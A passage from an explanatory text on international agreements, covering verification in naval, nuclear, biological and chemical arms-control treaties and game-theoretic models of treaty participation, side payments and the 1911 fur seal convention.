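The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the large warships of five powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty did not provide for inspections.

The Washington Naval Treaty hardly needed inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons, so one illegal ship of that size would have equaled a ninth of Japan's total allowance and been very hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman document that the British Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but expected that "large excess would be readily detected".

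The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections might have solved this, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain did not want anyone to see how few supplies it had. Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and feared that the French would learn from an inspection that the guarantee was worthless.

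Good information kept countries complying with the naval treaty while they wanted its limits, but it could not make Japan go on accepting them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japanese naval leaders had long resented the inferior ratio, and politics in Tokyo had turned against cooperation with the Western powers. Many people count the treaty as a failure because it prevented neither a new arms race nor a war. Coe and Vaynman judge it more kindly because it held down spending on large warships for over a decade, and both views can be right.

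### SALT and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on strategic missiles. Washington wanted extensive inspections on Soviet territory, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. Eight years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement that limited missile launchers but required no such inspections.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better reconnaissance satellites. Missiles in fixed silos were easy to count from above, so neither side had to open its bases. Another explanation is that missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so a satellite could find a launch site without showing what it was for. By 1971, American intelligence could distinguish them because missiles had moved into silos and space rockets had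 become larger. The two explanations are compatible, since better satellite images are more useful when missiles and space rockets look different.

SALT I came with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. If one side could strike first and then shoot down most of the other's surviving missiles, it might be tempted to attack. The other side would then build more missiles to overwhelm the defences, and both would spend heavily without becoming safer.

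Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as purposes of negotiation, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's approach to the ABM Treaty. A government that signs partly to gain an advantage has less reason to stay in the agreement when the advantage disappears.

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and left in June 2002. It argued that the Cold War was over and that it needed defences against missiles from smaller hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw if it cited extraordinary events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds the same condition in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better verification would not have saved the ABM Treaty, because the United States said openly that it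 wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of them were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify a ban.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the United States would use them to study other Soviet weapons. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into plants that held secrets about stealth technology and radar.

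In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators found a narrower solution. Inspectors would have close access to only one missile production site on each side. At the Soviet site, where the factory also made permitted missiles, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The Americans knew that some violations could escape this system, but thought it good enough. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections, partly to hide waste and incompetence.

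The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and accused the United States of placing launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

The United States and Russia still disagree about who broke the INF Treaty. Washington blamed Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. If Russia did cheat, the treaty failed at the third step of verification, because Washington knew about the violation and considered it serious, but five years of protests did not change Russia's behaviour. If China was the greater concern, the treaty might have ended even if Russia had complied.

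### START and New START

START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its unusually intrusive inspections. Each side could make routine and short-notice visits and could also keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile limited by the treaty. The parties settled disputes about compliance through diplomacy and a joint commission.

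New START replaced this approach in 2011 with periodic inspections and exchanges of data. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty left out.

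By then the inspections had stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. In January 2023 the US State Department accused Russia of non-compliance for refusing to reschedule inspections and failing to attend meetings of the treaty's commission. The next month, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the West was seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Both sides had accepted inspections for years, but the war made the same information more sensitive, and the danger of exposing it ended the inspections.

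Both governments said they would still respect the caps. They could watch each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Neither abandoned the caps straight away, probably because their arsenals were so large that a few dozen extra warheads would have given either side little advantage.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the caps for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for new talks soon, but it dismissed the idea of keeping the limits informally (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and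 U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

The United States and Russia blame each other for the failure to extend New START. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly violating" in substance, and his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that DiNanno pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States for wanting to keep the option of expanding its arsenal.

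Russia's suspension clearly ended the inspections, but it may not have been what ended the limits, because the reasons Washington gave for rejecting them would have applied even if Russia had been complying. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. While it is still catching up, China has little reason to accept a cap that would make its inferiority permanent. It also cannot easily reassure Washington about what it will do with a larger arsenal. This is the commitment problem with three states, and an agreement between two of them does not solve it.

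Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was still declining talks under current conditions. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

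### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal inspection process. Members share information voluntarily and discuss their suspicions with one another. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention's procedures did not detect the programme and that defectors exposed it.

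The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It verifies the destruction of stockpiles, carries out routine inspections in the convention's 193 member states, and can investigate accusations. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining. The inspectorate could establish that Syria had not complied, and the other members suspended some of its rights, but neither protected the people Syria had already attacked.

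Inspections explain only part of the difference between the two conventions. Chemical weapons need large stocks, which inspectors can count and destroy. A dangerous microbe can grow from a tiny sample, and the same laboratory may use it to develop a vaccine. Inspectors would therefore need deep access to civilian laboratories, and might learn commercial secrets without being able to tell whether the work was for weapons. The United States rejected a proposal to verify the biological convention partly because it wanted to protect such secrets. The chemical industry had similar fears, but negotiators wrote limits on inspections that protected its trade secrets.

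The biological convention also fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which implies that states will not make a deal unless monitoring is good enough to deter cheating. States signed the convention even though monitoring was poor. Governments with no plans to build a weapon lose little by renouncing it, even if they cannot check that others have done the same, and the Soviet Union could sign because it had little fear of getting caught.

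## Participation: why large agreements tend to ask little

A country that never joins a treaty cannot violate it, so members have no violation to detect or punish. Free riding can therefore limit an agreement even when every member complies. Barrett makes this point by assuming that members always comply. In the earlier case, acting costs a country 4 and gives every country 3. With five countries, two sign and act, and get 2 each. The other three stay out and get 6 each. A third member would get only 5, so nobody else joins.

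Economists usually study participation with a two-stage game borrowed from research on cartels. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that few countries cooperate in such a game, and Barrett (1994) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion.

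### Why only three countries join

Suppose ten identical countries suffer from the same pollution. Cutting it by q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit cut by any country is worth b to every one of the ten. A country outside the agreement considers only its own benefit and stops when the next unit would cost more than b, so it cuts b units. Each of the k members of an agreement considers the benefit to all k, so it cuts kb units. The table sets b at 1.

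| Members | Total cuts | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). The group of three meets both conditions, because a member that left would still get 11.5 and an outsider that joined would drop from 15.5 to 14. The group of four is not internally stable, because any member can raise its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving.

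The same comparison works for a group of any size. A member that leaves cuts 1 unit instead of k, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. It loses k − 1 in benefits from its own smaller cut. It loses another k − 1 because each of the k − 1 remaining members now cuts one unit less. Its net gain from leaving is

(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

The net gain from leaving is zero for a group of three and positive for every larger group, because the savings from leaving grow with the square of the membership while the losses grow only in proportion to it. The number of countries in the world doesn't affect this result. More harmful pollution doesn't make larger groups stable either, because a higher b multiplies the savings and the losses equally. Harstad adds that a pair is also stable if countries that would do equally well inside or outside the agreement stay out.

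With three members, total cuts rise from 10 to only 16, while full cooperation would raise them to 100. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) gives a formula for the share of the possible gains that such a group achieves. That share is about 12% with ten countries and about 0.1% with a hundred. Outsiders do better than members, so every country would prefer that others form the group, and if the countries are identical, the model doesn't determine which three will.

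### Large agreements when there is little to gain

Stable groups can be much larger if each country can only choose whether or not to act. Suppose there are 100 countries, and acting costs a country 90.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. A group of 91 will act, because each member's action is worth 91 to the group as a whole. If one member leaves, each remaining member's action is worth only 90 to the group, which is less than it costs, so they all stop. Every member knows this, so none leaves.

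| Cost of acting (c) | Members of the stable group | Total gain if all 100 countries acted | Total gain from the stable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 9,750 | about 290 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 4,950 | about 2,520 |
| 90.5 | 91 | 950 | about 860 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Membership is highest when countries gain least from cooperating, and Barrett found the same for threats of retaliation. But it is easy to overstate his conclusion that the international system does worst when the need is greatest. In the table, the group of 51 achieves far more than the smallest or largest group. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, reject Barrett's conclusion as a general rule because the relation between membership and the value of cooperation depends on how costs rise.

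Barrett applies the argument to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and which nearly every country has joined. In his view, the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Cooperating therefore gained them little more than acting alone would have. The treaty was needed to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it. This conclusion depends on an estimate of what governments would have done without the treaty, and a different estimate could imply that the treaty achieved more.

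Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza reach a similar result with a different, more recent model in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*. Members announce their targets before outsiders choose, which makes free riding less attractive because outsiders adjust to those targets. Large groups become stable when cleaning up pollution is cheap, but countries would then clean up nearly as much on their own.

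### Deep and narrow, or broad and shallow

In the ten-country example, members choose the cut that is best for the group, and this ambition drives countries away. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) examines what happens if members deliberately aim lower. They take account of only a fraction of the benefit to the group, whatever its size, and cut correspondingly less. The results below are for the same ten countries.

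| Share of the group's benefit that members consider | Stable membership | Each member's cut | Total cuts | Each member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Half | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 |

The broad agreement does better on every measure. It is shallow only compared with full cooperation, under which each country would cut 10 units. Its members cut slightly more than members of the narrow agreement because all ten share the effort.

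Modest targets still don't solve the free-rider problem. In this example, each member of a stable agreement cuts at most about 3.7 units, however many countries there are. With 100 countries, total cuts could reach about 370 units under a broad agreement, compared with 106 if only three countries joined and 10,000 under full cooperation.

A large agreement also needs a way to keep its target low. Once all ten countries have joined, each would gain if they all raised the cut to 10 units. If governments expect that to happen, some will stay out. A negotiating procedure can help keep the target low, for example by requiring members to accept the least ambitious proposal.

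Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge. In Harstad's model, the government choosing a pledge gives other countries' interests some weight, but less than its own. It may pledge slightly more than it would do alone because it fears that other countries will otherwise refuse to ratify or comply. Paris has 195 signatories, but its pledges are not legally binding. Only 37 countries accepted binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol. Harstad suggests that the broader Paris design is better when it brings in many more countries and reduces ambition only slightly.

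Broader agreements can sometimes be deeper too. In the basic model, a larger group wants deeper cuts because each cut benefits more members. In a repeated game, a larger membership also makes cheating less tempting, because a member that cheats loses more if cooperation ends. Countries have to choose between breadth and depth only when they can no longer increase both.

### When costs rise differently

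The limit of three depends on how marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises as countries cut more. In the ten-country example, it rises in a straight line. Karp and Simon prove that no more than three countries join if marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate and benefits are proportional to cuts. If that rate instead falls at some point, a group of any size can be stable. Karp and Simon see no good reason to rule this out, because countries often have several technologies to choose from.

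Suppose ten countries burn coal and could switch to gas or solar power. Every unit of pollution avoided is worth 1 to each of them. Gas avoids half a unit per country and costs 0.6, while solar avoids a full unit and costs 5.3. No country would adopt either on its own. If all ten adopt solar, each gains 4.7 after costs. If one leaves, solar is no longer worth its extra cost to the other nine, so they switch to gas and the country that left gains only 4.5. Each country therefore does better by staying, and all ten cooperate. Without the gas option, only six would.

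This agreement is fragile. If solar cost 5.55 instead of 5.3, a member would get 4.45 by staying and 4.5 by leaving, so the agreement would fail. It would also fail if solar cost only 5, because nine members would then keep using it after the tenth had left. A pair of countries using gas is stable at all three prices, so cooperation among the ten could also stop at two. Karp and Simon acknowledge that the stability of large agreements may be sensitive to the numbers.

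Large agreements are less likely when costs rise smoothly. Karp and Sakamoto let the cost of a cut grow with a power of its size, which is 2 in the ten-country example. Membership rises slowly as the power falls towards 1. Their formula gives a stable group of five at a power of 1.1 and 22 at 1.01, when cost is almost proportional to the cut. Large groups thus seem to need either nearly constant marginal costs or a technology that is worth using only if enough countries adopt it.

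### What the others do when a country leaves

In the basic game, a country that leaves assumes, perhaps short-sightedly, that the other members will stay. A group of four is unstable, so a member that leaves a group of five can expect another to follow. It would then be outside a group of three, with a payoff of 15.5 instead of the 17.5 it gets by staying. Five countries can therefore stay together if each foresees the second departure. Theorists call such a group farsightedly stable.

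A group of eight is stable for a similar reason. If one country left, two more would follow, and the first to leave would get 29.5 instead of 34. Harstad uses this reasoning to show that stable groups can have three, five or eight members, and that larger stable groups are possible if there are enough countries. In the ten-country example, eight members bring total cuts of 66, about four times as much as three do. But a group of all ten is not stable, because a country can leave, expect one more to follow, and then benefit from the remaining eight members' cuts. The calculation assumes that countries that leave can never return and that outsiders cannot join later.

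Other theorists have argued that all countries can cooperate. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this "grand stable coalition" thesis, inspired by cooperative game theory, with the pessimistic one. Some of the optimistic work assumes that if one country leaves, all the others stop cooperating. With ten countries, leaving would then cut a member's payoff from 50 to 9.5, so nobody would leave. But the nine remaining countries would get 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate and 9.5 by stopping, so a country thinking of leaving can expect them to continue.

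In Karp and Sakamoto's less drastic version, any country can reopen an existing agreement, which dissolves it and starts new talks among all countries. Those talks may produce a small agreement or a large one, and nobody knows in advance which countries will join. Members of a small agreement soon abandon it because they might do better next time. Members of a large one keep it if they are patient and think another would take a long time to reach. A lasting agreement can therefore form after several others have failed.

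Sustaining a good agreement requires what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism" about future talks. If governments expect the next talks to succeed quickly, they will leave a good agreement in the hope of free riding on its successor. If they see little chance of success, they will settle for a mediocre one. The argument gives diplomacy a larger role than the basic model does, but it relies on one departure dissolving the whole agreement, which did not happen when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

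### Several agreements at once

Nearly all these models allow only one agreement. Harstad calls this unreasonable, since small groups can exist side by side, as they do in trade. In the ten-country example, three groups of three could form, with one country outside. Total cuts would be 28 instead of 16, and no country would gain by leaving its group or moving to another.

A column on VoxEU, an economics website, summarises Osmani and Tol's study of the case of two agreements. A second agreement makes a noticeable difference when there are few countries but hardly any when there are many. If two small groups form among a dozen countries, about half the countries cooperate, but if they form among 200, nearly all the countries remain outside. The column suggests that separate treaties suit regional problems such as acid rain better than climate change. For climate, it recommends talks among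 the twenty or so largest emitters, since even two or three rival treaties among them would reduce emissions.

Allowing any number of groups makes little difference. If the whole world divided itself into groups of three, each country would cut 3 units instead of 1. Total cuts would triple at most, whereas full cooperation among 100 countries would multiply them by 100.

### Membership in practice

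Real agreements usually have many more than three members. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average international environmental agreement has 25 members, and that more than three quarters have over five. Osmani and Tol acknowledge that the standard model cannot explain treaties with as many members as the Montreal Protocol. Economists call this mismatch the "paradox of international agreements".

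The basic model's prediction that three countries will sign a treaty is plainly wrong. Real negotiators can use tools that the model leaves out, including payments to reluctant countries, entry thresholds, trade penalties and the length of the agreement. The model is better at explaining the incentive to stay out. Karp and Simon cite laboratory experiments that moderately support its prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

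Large memberships may also be compatible with the theory if the treaties require little. Finus cites studies finding that the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, and two European treaties on sulphur emissions, all set targets below the optimal level. That fits the modest version of the model. But allowing for shallow treaties also makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can count a small treaty as confirmation and dismiss a large one as shallow. A treaty would count against the theory if many countries joined it and gave up a great deal that they would otherwise have kept, without payments or penalties to hold them in. Membership figures alone cannot identify such a treaty, because they do not measure how much members gave up.

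## Unequal costs and benefits, and payments between members

Most of the participation models above treat countries as identical. Harstad acknowledges that this assumption leaves out payments between them. Real countries want different things from a treaty, and a treaty that benefits the group as a whole may leave some members worse off.

### Four ways in which countries differ

Countries differ in how much they benefit from an agreement. A low-lying island gains more from a climate treaty than a mountainous oil exporter does. Compliance costs also differ, since a country with old, wasteful power stations can cut its emissions more cheaply than one that has already replaced them.

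A state's power also affects the terms it can get, mainly through what it can do if the talks fail. A state that expects to win an arms race loses little by refusing to limit arms, so it can demand better terms.

Finally, one state may be better at detecting violations than the other. In the earlier weapons example, a state kept its promise if its discount factor was at least 1/(1 + q), where q was the chance that the other side would detect a violation. That threshold applies to each state separately. Suppose B always notices when A cheats, but A notices only a quarter of B's violations. A then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, and B needs at least 0.8. If both have a discount factor of 0.7, A would keep the agreement and B would break it, even though their payoffs are the same.

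Payments between members can make up for unequal benefits or costs. They help less when some members' actions are harder to observe than others', because the payer still has to find out whether it got what it paid for.

### When the best deal hurts one side

Suppose two countries, A and B, share a pollution problem. Cutting q units costs either country q²/2, and each unit cut by either country is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. Acting alone, each country cuts until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that country, so A cuts 3 units and B cuts 1. Together they value each unit at 4, so the pair does best if each cuts 4 units.

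| Arrangement | A's cut | B's cut | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Best cuts for the pair | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Unequal cuts, no payment | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Best cuts, and A pays B 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The cuts that maximize the total payoff raise it from 11 to 16, but B would lose 3.5 and therefore refuse. B would also refuse any treaty that required the same cut from both. The most it could get from such a treaty is 2, with cuts of 2 units each, and it already gets 3.5 without one because it benefits from the cuts A makes anyway.

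Unequal obligations help. If A cuts 4 units and B cuts 2, both do better than without an agreement, and together they gain 3 of the 5 points available. With a side payment, they can gain all 5. B will accept any payment above 3.5 and A will pay anything below 8.5, so a payment of 6 splits the gain equally.

The payment creates another promise that a member could break. If A pays at the start of each year, B can take the money and cut only 1 unit, which gives it 10.5 that year instead of 6. If A would respond by ending the deal for good, B keeps its word only if its discount factor is at least 0.64. If A instead pays at the end of the year, B has no reason to cheat, but A can cut 3 units, pay nothing and get 16.5 instead of 10. A keeps its word only if its discount factor is at least 0.72. Smaller, more frequent instalments reduce the problem because neither side can gain much by cheating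 before the other notices.

### Adding members that contribute little

Differences between countries can make large agreements stable even without payments between members. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, let countries vary both in how much they gain from emitting and in how much pollution harms them. Large coalitions can then be stable, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and these countries hardly cut their emissions.

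A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Three large countries each gain 1 from every unit cut, and cutting q units costs each of them q²/2, as in the ten-country example. Four minor countries each gain only 0.1 per unit, and any given cut costs them 140 times as much as it costs a large country. Two different agreements are stable in this case.

| Members | Number of members | Total cuts by all seven countries |
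|---|---|---|
| The three large countries | 3 | 9.0 |
| Two large countries and the four minor ones | 6 | 5.9 |

Each minor member of the larger agreement cuts about 0.02 units. It loses almost nothing by joining, and the large members cut slightly more because they now take its interests into account. But the third large country does better outside, so the larger agreement achieves much less despite having twice as many members. Pavlova and de Zeeuw conclude that without payments, a small coalition of countries that matter is always better than a large coalition of minor ones, and that the large coalition might do better only with payments.

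### What payments can add

According to *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty, 2007), a coalition can be stable if its members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what each would get if it alone left. Payments between members can then make staying worthwhile for everyone.

In the ten-country example, a group of four identical countries fails this test because its members get 56 in total but would need 62 to keep everyone in.

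Suppose the total benefit of each unit is still 10, but one country receives 7.3 of it and the other nine receive 0.3 each. If all ten cooperate, each cuts 10 units, and the main beneficiary gets 680 while each of the others loses 20. By leaving, the main beneficiary would get about 204 and any of the others about 26. These payoffs from leaving add up to about 440, less than the coalition's total of 500. The main beneficiary needs to pay the others about 416 altogether to keep them in, and it can pay up to 476 before it would do better by leaving. With these payments, all ten countries can stay together, whereas only three would with equal benefits.

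How members divide the gains from cooperation affects whether they stay in the agreement. An equal split would give the main beneficiary about 89, so it would leave the coalition, where it could get 204 on its own. *Asymmetry optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* reports a numerical exercise in which several standard sharing rules, including the Nash bargaining solution (here, the equal split), fail to meet the conditions for a good agreement. McGinty instead gives each member what it could get by leaving, then divides the remainder according to benefits and costs.

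Other models also suggest that payments help most when countries differ. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, by Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, examines differences in cost and in environmental damage separately. According to a survey of this literature by Sartzetakis (2018), differences between countries do not improve cooperation by themselves in this model, but when payments are allowed, cooperation increases with the gap in damage. In the climate simulation in *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*, suitable payments could induce almost all countries to sign.

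### Who makes the payers pay?

Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when a treaty depends on credible threats, payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation it can sustain. Negotiators can usually find a division of costs that leaves everyone better off. Getting countries to honour it is harder, and a promise to pay needs enforcement as much as a promise to cut pollution.

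Suppose five rich countries already control their pollution because each gains by doing so, while ten poor countries do not. Controlling pollution in one poor country would cost 2.5 and would be worth 1 to each rich country. One or two rich countries would not pay for this, but three together would. To cover all ten poor countries, the three would spend 25 in total, or about 8.3 each, and each would receive benefits worth 10. The other two rich countries would also receive 10 and pay nothing.

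Each of the three payers has good reason to continue, because if one stopped, the other two would together be spending 25 for benefits worth 20, and they would stop too. A fourth payer would leave, because the scheme would continue without it. Payments triple the number of countries controlling pollution, from five to fifteen, but some rich countries now free ride on the others' payments.

Barrett sees the same shift in the Montreal Protocol, which has a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. Rich countries were willing to cut their own emissions, so the difficulty was getting them to pay into the fund. Barrett developed the argument in *International cooperation for sale* (2001), where payments increase participation when countries are strongly asymmetric. This is compatible with McGinty's result, which concerns whether the coalition has enough money to keep everyone in, rather than whether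 the members who have the money will hand it over.

### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. In 1911 the United States controlled the Pribilof Islands, Russia controlled the Commander Islands, and Japan controlled Robben Island. On land, hunters could kill young males and spare the breeding females. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted at sea, where they could not easily choose their targets and lost many of the seals they shot.

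The United States government received substantial royalties from the trade in seal skins, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*. It first claimed jurisdiction over the seals beyond its coastal waters. An arbitration tribunal rejected that claim in 1893 and wrote its own rules for protecting the seals. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* describes how those rules failed, hunting at sea increased, and the seal population neared collapse.

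In 1897 the United States banned its own citizens from hunting seals at sea and invited the other three powers to a conference. Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, declined to attend, according to *North Pacific Sealing Convention*. The United States and the other two powers agreed on a ban anyway, but their treaty could not take effect without Britain, which disapproved of it, according to the notes to the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. The ban would have required Canada to give up its catch for too little in return.

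The *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911) banned all four powers from hunting seals at sea north of the thirtieth parallel, with an exception for indigenous people hunting from canoes without firearms. Countries that killed seals on land gave the others a share of each year's skins.

| Country with the breeding islands | Share to Canada | Share to Japan | Share to the United States | Share to Russia |
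|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 15% | – | – |
| Russia | 15% | 15% | – | – |
| Japan | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |

If the United States took 20,000 skins, for example, it kept 14,000 and gave Canada and Japan 3,000 each. It also paid Britain and Japan an advance of 200,000 dollars each when the treaty took effect, which it could recover by keeping some of their skins later. In a normal year, each of the two would receive at least 1,000 skins from the American herd. If the United States stopped commercial killing to let the herd recover, it owed each of them 10,000 dollars a year instead, unless the herd fell below 100,000.

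The negotiators also noticed that a country could avoid sharing skins by killing no seals. Russia and Japan could suspend killing during the first five years, but they promised to kill at least 5% of their herds each year for the last ten years of the initial term, subject to limits that protected the seals.

The shares gave Canada and Japan a reason to want the herds to grow. If either country resumed hunting at sea, it would risk losing its skins. The herds' owners delivered the skins every year, so Canada and Japan never had to rely on one large payment in the distant future.

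The treaty backed the payments with enforcement. Any party could seize a ship that was hunting illegally on the high seas, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. The parties closed their ports to such ships and banned imports of sealskins that lacked a certificate from the country that owned the herd. The import ban also discouraged outsiders from hunting seals, because they could not sell the skins in the United States, Russia, Japan or the British Empire's main fur market in London.

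The treaty ran for fifteen years and then continued until a party gave twelve months' notice. Japan gave notice on 23 October 1940. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1940) contains a translation of the note and of Japan's terms for a replacement. Japan wanted to hunt at sea again, stop sharing skins, and set the total number of seals in the North Pacific at 850,000. The last demand suggests how far the herds had recovered since 1911, when the negotiators included special terms in case the three herds fell below a combined 124,500.

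In June 1941, Grew suggested that Japan might want revenge for the American decision to end a trade treaty, or might expect large profits. But he pointed out that Japan had for many years given the same reasons for revision. He also expected American import rules to keep out skins taken at sea, which would limit the profits.

The treaty's success may have weakened it, because a larger herd made hunting at sea more tempting. But relations between Japan and the United States were collapsing at the same time, which could also explain why the treaty ended. The ban still lasted almost thirty years, whereas the 1897 attempt never took effect. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a new fur seal convention in 1957.

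### Inequality and talk in the laboratory

Treaties like this one are too few and too different to show what inequality does by itself. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested its effect with 240 students in groups of six. Each student started with 40 euros and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group reached 120 euros, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 50% chance of losing it all.

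A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In some groups, it had every player contribute 2 euros per round, leaving each with 34. In others, it had three players contribute 4 euros per round and three contribute nothing, leaving the poor players with 28 euros and the rich players with 40. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements during the game about how much they intended to give.

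| | Equal groups that reached the target | Unequal groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Both kinds of group still needed 84 euros, or 14 per player. A rich player who gave 14 euros kept a certain 26, compared with an expected 20 from giving nothing and gambling. A poor player could expect 14 euros either way, so equal contributions gave the poor no financial reason to cooperate. In the groups that succeeded, rich players tended to give more, which reduced the inequality. It helped when they signalled early that they would do this.

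With only ten groups in each version, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The evidence that announcements help seems stronger, since 13 of 20 groups succeeded with them and 7 of 20 without. But the players faced a known target and a shared disaster, which made the game closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma and made non-binding talk more likely to help.

### Do rivals care who gains more?

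So far, a country has accepted any deal that leaves it better off. Rival states may also ask whether the deal helps the other side more, since today's trading partner could be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that this concern for relative gains is a separate obstacle to cooperation, which theories based on cheating had missed. He wrote a state's utility as

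U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds a gap in the partner's favour. He expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies.

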